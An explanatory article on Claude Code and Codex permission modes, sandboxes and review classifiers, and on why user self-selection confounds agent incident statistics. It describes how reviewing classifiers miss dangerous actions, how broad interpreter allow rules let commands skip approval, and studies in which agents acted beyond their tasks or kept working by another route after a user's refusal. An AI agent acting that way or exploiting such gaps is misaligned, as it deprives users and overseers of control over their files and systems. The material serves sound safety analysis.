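# How users' choice of permission mode affects AI agent safety statistics

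## What permission modes do and what an incident rate counts

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model works on a task by running commands on a computer. The agent reads and edits files, installs software and sometimes deletes things. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let the user choose a permission mode, which determines which actions the agent can take immediately and which the user or a second model must check first. In some modes, nobody checks the agent's actions before they run.

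The choice of permission mode affects safety statistics as well as safety. When an agent deletes a folder its user wanted to keep, the loss depends on what the model tried to do, what the mode allowed, and what the user had left accessible to the agent. Users mostly pick their own modes, and those who turn the checks off may work quite differently from those who leave them on. A developer's count of harmful events combines the effects of all these factors.

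### One command on its way to the disk

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in a project, and the model chooses to delete a folder called `old-results`. The model cannot delete the folder itself. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here the command line) and gives the command to run. In this case the command is `rm -rf old-results`, which removes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The software around the model receives the tool call and determines how to handle it. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. An instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but it does not alter those rules.

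Claude Code first compares the command with any rules the user or an organisation has set. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An allow rule lets a type of command run without asking the user. Users can write one by hand or create one from the approval prompt for a shell command, which can include the option "Yes, and don't ask again". Choosing that option saves a rule that normally applies to every later session in the same code repository.

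If no rule applies to a command, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code's form of manual approval, Claude Code shows the user the command and runs it only if the user approves. In auto mode, a reviewed mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks the command. In `bypassPermissions`, a permissive mode, the command runs immediately. Deny rules still block commands in this mode and ask rules still prompt the user, but allow rules have no effect because commands already run without approval by default.

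Even the permissive mode keeps a few checks. Before running `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and denies the command if no one answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands, and a user can turn it off with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

A sandbox may still block a command, whoever approved it. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. It does little to protect `old-results`, because the folder is inside the project, where a coding agent has to be able to write. If the model had tried to delete a folder of family photographs elsewhere on the disk, the sandbox could have stopped it even after a careless approval.

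### The same command in Codex

Codex has separate settings for two choices that a single mode name tends to combine. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically access, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The usual pairing is `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Commands can then change files inside the project folder, with the network off by default, and Codex asks only when a command needs to go beyond these limits. Another setting determines whether those requests go to the user or to a reviewing model.

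Under that pairing, the agent may delete `old-results` without asking, since routine commands inside the workspace need no approval. It is less clear whether `rm -rf` counts as routine. An unofficial forum answer, *How do permissions work in Codex?*, lists `rm` among the commands that still trigger a prompt unless the policy is never to ask.

The photograph folder, which is outside the workspace, shows how the approval policy differs from the sandbox mode. With the policy `on-request`, the deletion needs approval from the user or the reviewing model. With the policy `never` and the sandbox still on, the agent doesn't ask for approval and the deletion fails. Full Access combines `never` with the sandbox mode `danger-full-access`, which removes the workspace boundary, so the agent deletes the photographs without asking.

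Codex used to have a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which asked before any command outside a trusted set. In *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, Vaughan (2026) dates its retirement to version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley (2026) found that the next release would not start a session with the old setting in place. Users who want Codex to ask before every `git push`, for example, now have to write a rule for it. Manual approval is therefore a stricter check in Claude Code than in Codex, so incident rates in the two products' manual modes are not directly comparable.

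The table lists the permission modes as of late 2026. The Claude Code rows are based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its later revision, and the Codex rows are based on *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page.

| Setting | Kind of mode | What runs without approval | What happens to the rest |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code: Manual (`default`) | Manual approval | Reads | The user decides |
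| Claude Code: `acceptEdits` | Manual approval, loosened | Reads, file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the working directory | The user decides |
| Claude Code: `plan` | Planning only | Reads; the classifier can approve other commands | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code: `auto` | Reviewed | Reads and edits in the working directory | The classifier decides, with a few prompts to the user |
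| Claude Code: `dontAsk` | Fixed list | Reads and pre-approved actions | Claude Code denies it |
| Claude Code: `bypassPermissions` | Permissive | Nearly everything | A few actions still prompt |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Manual approval at the sandbox boundary | Reads, edits and routine commands in the workspace | The user decides |
| Codex: Auto-review | Reviewed | The same as under Ask for approval | A reviewer agent decides |
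| Codex: Full Access | Permissive | Everything, with no sandbox | Nothing is left to decide |

Other agents have equivalents under other names. In 2025, Google's Gemini CLI had a "yolo" mode, and the code editor Cursor had a setting called Run Everything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `--yolo` as an alias for the Codex option that turns off both the sandbox and approvals.

The default permission modes change as often as the mode names do. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code started sessions in Manual unless the user had chosen another mode. That version made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, but only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Version 2.1.233 extended the change to native Windows, and version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan. Unattended runs launched with `claude -p` still start in Manual. OpenAI recommends Ask for approval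 for most tasks, and its desktop app shows Auto-review and Full Access in the menu only after the user enables them in settings.

### How a reviewed mode routes an action

Even a reviewed mode lets some actions run without review. In Claude Code's auto mode, these include most file reads and edits inside the working directory, and commands that match an allow rule. A broad rule that permits any Python command permits whatever a Python script can do, so Claude Code suspends rules of that kind when the user enters auto mode and restores them afterwards. Narrow rules, such as one for running a test suite, stay in force. A rule permitting every `rm` command is not on Anthropic's list of suspended rules, so if a user had one, auto mode would apparently let the agent delete `old-results` without review.

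Most other actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Actions go to the second stage only if the filter flags them, and there the model reasons before it decides.

In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the results of tool calls because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine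 whether the agent found the number in a lookup or made it up.

Whether the classifier blocks the deletion of `old-results` depends on what the user wrote. Before a command such as `rm -rf`, Claude Code checks whether the project has uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. The default rules block commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. To lift such a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "delete old-results" would probably be enough, but "free up some space" probably would not.

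When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. Anthropic's original design ended the run at that point.

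Codex's Auto-review dates from April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents it as an alternative to a default mode that often asked for approval and a Full Access mode that gave up oversight. It covers only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewer is a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives a shortened transcript that includes tool outputs and the main agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. The reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's classifier, but also more text that an attacker or the main agent could have shaped. Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn.

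If a Codex agent ruins files inside its workspace under Auto-review, the reviewer may never have received the command. The event would still be counted as an incident in a reviewed mode, but it would not be evidence of how good the reviewer is.

A mode's name can also mislead because what an agent can do unchecked depends on its effective permissions, which combine the mode with allow rules and the sandbox. A Claude Code user in Manual mode can set the sandbox to allow commands automatically, and most commands inside it then run without a prompt. In `acceptEdits`, `rm` runs without a prompt inside the working directory, so a user in that mode has not approved the deletion of `old-results` either. OpenAI cautions that broad allow rules often remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to protect. Effective permissions can also change between software versions while mode names stay the same.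 Vaughan reports that before version 0.150.0 the Codex sandbox on Linux and Windows silently let commands reach paths it could not evaluate, and that it now blocks them.

### Counting the harm

An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use, called the exposure. For agents, exposure might be measured in sessions, tool calls or hours.

An example with invented numbers shows how comparing incident rates can mislead, depending on what the incidents are divided by. A beach with a lifeguard has 100,000 swims in a summer and four serious accidents. A beach without one has 25,000 swims and one serious accident. Both beaches have four accidents per 100,000 swims, even though four of the five accidents happened at the guarded beach. But if a swim lasts half an hour at the guarded beach and two hours at the other, each beach has 50,000 hours of swimming, and the guarded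 beach has four times as many accidents per hour.

None of these figures measures the lifeguard's effect, because the swimmers chose their beach. This is self-selection, in which people sort themselves into groups that differ in more than the thing under study. Weak swimmers and families with small children prefer a beach with a lifeguard. Swimming ability is a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of beach and the chance of an accident. The guarded beach may therefore have the worse rate even if its lifeguard saves many people. Other confounders can skew the comparison the opposite way, for instance if strong swimmers choose the unguarded beach for its bigger waves.

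Agent users sort themselves in much the same way. Anthropic tells them to use `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. When a command goes wrong, a user who follows this advice may lose little, while one who ignores it may lose a whole home directory. Both count as users of the same mode.

An agent that never waits for approval may run far more commands in a session than one that does, so the modes can rank differently by incidents per session than by incidents per tool call. Users can also switch modes during a session. In Claude Code, they can move from Manual to auto with a keystroke, so if sessions are classified by starting mode, an incident may be counted under a mode it didn't happen in.

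Then there is the count of harmful events. If a user in Manual mode refuses the deletion of `old-results`, no harm follows and most incident counts would stay at zero. In a permissive mode the same model, proposing the same command for the same reason, produces an incident. Written out for a single mode:

incident rate = dangerous attempts per unit of exposure × (1 − catch rate) × share of uncaught attempts that do harm

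The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a person or a reviewing model stops before they run. Attempts depend mostly on the model but also on the tasks people give it. The last term depends on sandboxes, backups and whatever the user has left accessible to the agent.

When a developer reports that its agent rarely causes harm, the low rate could be due to a careful model, watchful users, or a large number of sessions in containers with nothing in them worth losing. Likewise, if most harm is reported in permissive modes, the cause could be missing checks, a larger volume of work in those modes, or a tendency for the people who choose them to give the agent riskier jobs.

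## How users come to run agents without approval

Neither Claude Code nor Codex starts in a permissive mode by default, so nearly everyone who runs either agent without approval has changed the mode. Some are tired of clicking through approval prompts, and some have set up a disposable machine where a bad command can do little damage.

### Why people turn the checks off

Many people tire of the approval prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people asked about permissions in the survey, about a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Deadlines have a similar effect. Another interviewee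 said that if they had three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. How careful a person is may therefore change from week to week, which wouldn't show up in a comparison between groups of users.

Checks also delay legitimate work. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues showed 9,280 of 10,000 actions running inside the sandbox. The other 720 had to run outside it, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone, often for an ordinary network call or a short Python script. They describe users responding by switching to Full Access, writing very broad allow rules, or approving commands they don't fully understand. Only switching to Full Access changes the name of the mode. They don't report how many OpenAI staff switched, but they found a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic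 who allowed every command beginning with `python`.

Sandboxes can also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic calls its sandbox high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files and lists a poorly fitting sandbox as one cause of 41. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails this way, some agents offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. In the forum post *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost about 240 GB of files had turned on Full Access because Codex could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts.

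Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, and users there had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or enable Full Access. The operating system may therefore confound figures from that period, because Windows users had an extra reason to choose Full Access and lacked a protection that other users had.

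An agent running overnight has nobody there to approve its actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's default restrictions often made long background sessions impossible. A user who wants such a session has to list the permitted commands in advance, remove the checks, or use a reviewed mode such as Claude Code's auto mode. The vehicle-autonomy company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also reports there that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

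Sometimes an employer chooses the permission mode. Garner Health, another customer in the announcement, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example configuration that permits only read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, which rules out Full Access. Employees cannot override settings of this kind. Both examples steer people away from permissive modes, though an employer could also impose one. When the employer sets the mode, selection happens among companies rather than employees, and a company that manages its agents closely may also take other precautions.

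Some people also enter a permissive mode by accident, for example by activating Full Access in Codex unintentionally. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code opens a project in Manual mode even if the project's own settings specify `bypassPermissions`, so a downloaded repository cannot remove the checks. But if the user started the session with bypass mode available, it comes just before auto mode when switching modes from the keyboard. Someone who wants the review that auto mode provides could stop one keypress early and run the agent without any review.

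### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The best evidence on how people's habits change is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. The findings on approval come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

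Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects growing trust, and that some of it may come from users changing a default that asked them to approve each action.

The people at the far end of that curve are unusually heavy users, since reaching 750 sessions between late September and mid-February meant starting about five a day. Some of them may have preferred to work without approval prompts from the beginning, while more cautious people may have used the tool less and never reached 750. The curve groups sessions by how much each account had already used the product, so it mixes changes in people's habits with changes in which people remain.

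Interruptions also rose with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to step in because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong.

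Experienced users' extra interruptions are evidence against the simple view that permissive users have stopped paying attention, since someone has to follow the work to interrupt it. But Anthropic plotted interruptions against experience, not permission mode. Even if 40% of the most experienced users' sessions ran on full auto-approval, more than half did not, and the extra interruptions could have come from those. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The two results can both be right, because the staff figures count interventions per session rather than per turn.

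Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About two-thirds said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and roughly a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

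Many experienced permissive users probably aren't careless, but their attention protects them better against long mistakes than against quick ones. A watchful user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but has almost no chance of stopping `rm -rf old-results`, which may finish before the line appears on the screen.

### How often people say no

Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default, that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In March it had reported 93%. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

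A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97. The contrast with plans does show that people push back when they have something substantial to read, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user can reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, but has little reason to object to a request to run the tests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who saw a dangerous command planted among ordinary ones, is a more direct test of attention. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from fatigue, better-behaved models, or sceptical users moving to auto mode and no longer seeing the prompts.

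Surveys give some support to Anthropic's reading. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, against 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

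The announcement also reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. This counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users count for more. It excludes unattended runs, where the case for skipping approval is strongest, and any change of mode after a session starts. The February figures measured whether a session ran without manual approval, not which mode it started in, so the 25% figure is not an update of them.

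Sixty-two percent of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The share who have ever used bypass mode can't be determined from this figure, because it counts someone who once exempted a command for running tests the same as someone who always works in bypass mode.

### Manual mode with broad allow rules

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a shell allow rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a hand-made rule has a broad one. If they are percentages of only the users with hand-made rules, about half of those users have a broad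 one, or roughly a quarter of all active command-line users.

Anthropic treats a rule that allows an interpreter, such as Python, as equivalent in practice to allowing every command. Suppose a user in Manual mode has a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`. If the agent proposes `rm -rf old-results`, Claude Code asks first. If the agent proposes a one-line Python command that deletes the same folder, the rule allows it and the command runs without a prompt. The agent may do this without trying to evade the prompt, since Python is an ordinary way to handle files. An agent can also switch to another method after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether that method respected the refusals.

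In a count of incidents by mode, the Python deletion would fall under manual approval, although nobody approved it. If enough users have rules like this, the incident rate for "manual" sessions partly measures agents running unchecked, so comparing it with the rate for bypass mode will understate the effect of asking users for approval.

Switching from auto mode to Manual can even reduce oversight. Auto mode suspends interpreter rules, so if a user has a broad rule allowing Python commands, switching to Manual, perhaps to be more careful, restores that rule and removes the only check on those commands.

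Trębacz and colleagues found a more extreme case in a Codex configuration file that always allowed the command `codex exec --yolo`. Even in a cautious mode, an agent using this file could have launched an unrestricted copy of Codex without asking.

Public configuration files show the same habit in more detail. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from GitHub and found that 22.2% allowed `rm` with any arguments, 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed the JavaScript interpreter Node, and 19.7% allowed `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository. The search command `find`, which can also run other commands on whatever it finds, was allowed in 29% of the files. Developers usually keep these files out of public repositories, so the sample includes only people who published theirs, perhaps through inexperience. UpGuard also sells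 security products, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figures for interpreters are lower than Anthropic's, perhaps because it counted files, and a user with many projects may have broad rules in only a few of them.

Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule, so a user who switches to bypass mode usually has little left to stop a command.

Some users may believe they have restricted an agent when they have only given it written instructions. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called `CLAUDE.md`. People put rules there such as "never commit secrets", but, as with any prompt, the software does not enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public files of this kind and found that about 4% to 16% of their security rules matched a control that Claude Code already provides, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a user can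 turn a ban on one particular command into a deny rule, but no built-in control can recognise a secret inside a commit. Yan did not measure whether users had switched the matching controls on, so the share of written rules that are enforced could be lower.

### How permissive users may differ

Experience is the best-documented difference between users who run agents without approval and those who don't. Experienced users probably write clearer instructions and notice trouble sooner, which should lower the incident rate for a given task. But they may also attempt tasks that beginners would not, which would raise the overall rate. Anthropic's February study linked experience to auto-approval but did not measure harm at each level of experience, so the net effect is unknown.

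Longer tasks should raise the number of incidents per session, though not necessarily per command. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic did not report how many of the long turns ran in permissive modes. For its public API, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The model used to make those estimates tended to overestimate human involvement, but the results suggest that agents get less supervision on harder work.

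The amount of work also differs between modes. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and it credits the mode with increasing output. Busy developers may also be the most likely to adopt it. Either way, auto mode users give the agent more chances to do harm in a week.

Running agents on disposable machines would lower the rate, perhaps by a great deal. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, but this doesn't show where their agents were running. Anthropic's 25% figure for bypass mode does not separate sessions in containers from sessions on a user's main laptop, so it could reflect a sensible practice or a reckless one.

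Backups make permanent loss less likely without changing how often an agent deletes the wrong thing. One interviewee in the same study relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, to make mistakes recoverable. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable. They don't break this figure down by permission mode, and it probably overstates the usual damage, since people who can quickly restore a folder have little reason to post about it.

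Access to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, would make incidents more serious and perhaps more likely to be reported. The surveys give mixed evidence on whether people are more careful when the stakes are higher. About 31% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 38% worked on projects involving production systems and 32% on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those working on systems that could cause such harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven action types. This finding concerns how people answer approval prompts, not whether they turn them off.

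Ignorance of the risks does not explain loose approval well either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It may exist because people who approve loosely run into more incidents.

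The same survey found no significant link between the autonomy developers gave their agents and their use of safeguards in any of the 110 pairs that Wu and colleagues compared across 11 kinds of work. Higher autonomy did go with looser approval in 48 of 77 pairs. The sample was small and not random, the answers were self-reported, and a developer's rating of an agent's autonomy is not the same as a permission mode. Even with these limits, the results don't support assuming that permissive users have protected themselves in other ways.

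## What each mode stops when the experimenter assigns it

When users choose their own modes, any difference in harm between the modes may come from the users. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving a person and a reviewing model the same command to judge, or by running the same tasks in each mode. Such experiments measure separate parts of the path from a mode to a loss:

expected harm = dangerous actions attempted × (1 − catch rate) × damage within reach

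Expected harm extends the formula for an incident rate by weighting each event by its severity. In a plain incident count, a lost scratch file and a lost customer database are one event each.

### What approval, review and a sandbox each change

Manual approval and review by a second model both reduce harm by catching harmful actions. A sandbox mostly limits the damage those actions can do. A permissive mode catches almost none of them, so the outcome depends on whether the model avoids harmful actions in the first place and on what precautions the user has taken.

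As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions in 1,000 sessions, and each would lose the user ten hours of work. In a permissive mode on an ordinary laptop, the expected loss is 200 hours. A reviewer that catches 80% of the actions cuts this to 40 hours. Without a reviewer, a sandbox that limits the average loss to one hour per action cuts the total to 20 hours. A user who runs a permissive mode in a well-made container may therefore be safer than one who relies on a reviewer and gives the agent access to the whole disk.

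Multiplying averages like this assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to miss actions that cause minor and serious harm. A reviewer that lets minor harm through but stops serious harm is better than its catch rate suggests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when it tested Codex's reviewer on 84 actions that broke limits stated in the user's request. The reviewer rated 76 of them as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk.

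In practice, the sandbox may be the only protection for most actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, more than 90% of actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer denied seven of the rest. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The number of dangerous attempts depends on both the model and the software around it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the permission checks off, gave agents 500 harmless tasks such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which an agent did something outside the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that tends to stop and ask whether to continue. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks, so its lower rate was not simply the result of doing less. When people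 rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were harmless, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

The user's wording also affects the rate. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage telling the agent what it was allowed to touch in 76 paired tasks, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

A mode can also raise the number of attempts indirectly, by letting an agent work longer without a person. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four exchanges and a limit of ten. The share that ended in unsafe behaviour rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, which is proportionally much less than the increase in the limit. These were conversations with a simulated attacker, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding sessions.

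### People and auto mode judge the same commands

The largest direct comparison between human reviewers and a reviewing model comes from Anthropic, which cited it when making auto mode the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

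The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
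| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Self-selection can't explain this gap, because a person and auto mode both judged every command. Chance can't explain it either, because with this many commands, the 95% interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%.

A tester would have added very little as a second check behind auto mode. If each command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been blocked, six more than with auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so it would be wrong to treat the two checks as independent and multiply their miss rates.

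The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. But people who approve quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read carefully, and part of the fall would then come from a change in the mix of testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the planted command's position.

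The 13.6% catch rate for manual approval may not hold in other settings. The testers were working on other people's code and had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose home directory is at risk might read more closely. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the study's figure could be too high or too low. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study could not show whether people become more careful after a narrow escape.

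The experiment probably favoured the classifier because all the commands were clearly dangerous, which a model can recognise from the text. Deleting `old-results`, by contrast, is harmful only if the user still wants the folder, and the user knows that better than any classifier. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the users or the classifier blocked, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands each let through. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The gap is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it for plainly dangerous commands and people who have already clicked through dozens of prompts. The experiment gives little guidance for a careful user and a command whose danger depends on context.

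### When people catch more

People catch many more unsafe requests when reviewing is their whole job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional approval prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

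With a better prompt, reviewers caught even more unsafe requests. Some unsafe requests looked harmless on their own, such as one to send a file to an approved recipient after the agent had filled it with data the user wanted to keep private. Reviewers caught 67.5% of unsafe requests when they could read the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They caught 76% when the display linked these facts and stated their combined effect, although this last improvement could be due to chance.

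Reading the extra information raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the linked display. With the linked display, reviewers also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8%. Someone who answers 200 prompts a day would spend almost an hour more on them, and so would have a stronger reason to turn them off.

An experiment with people who don't write software found no advantage for automatic review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three groups, with 113 participants in total. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review actions, and the third wrote standing rules that allowed types of action, forbade them or required the agent to ask first. All three groups supervised the same simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages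 and spending money, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

The group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model. Human approval therefore did at least as well as automatic review, and by Yan's counts it stopped roughly 60% of the overreach.

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which deferred the decision to a later prompt. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still approved more overreach, so reducing prompts does not by itself make people more careful.

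The share of dangerous requests probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Anthropic's testers saw a long run of harmless commands with a single exception, which is closer to ordinary coding. The catch rate of manual approval therefore varies with the wording of the prompt, how often dangerous requests appear, and how many prompts came before.

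### How often reviewing models miss

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in employees' sessions. In these cases, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user would have approved. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

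Anthropic could have chosen a lower miss rate by accepting more interruptions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage clears most of these false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic found that, in the misses, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

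The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully. Its August experiment does not contradict this, because very few of the testers were careful.

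The classifier has changed since March. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more context about the project, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A catch rate for auto mode therefore depends on the classifier version as well as the set of tests.

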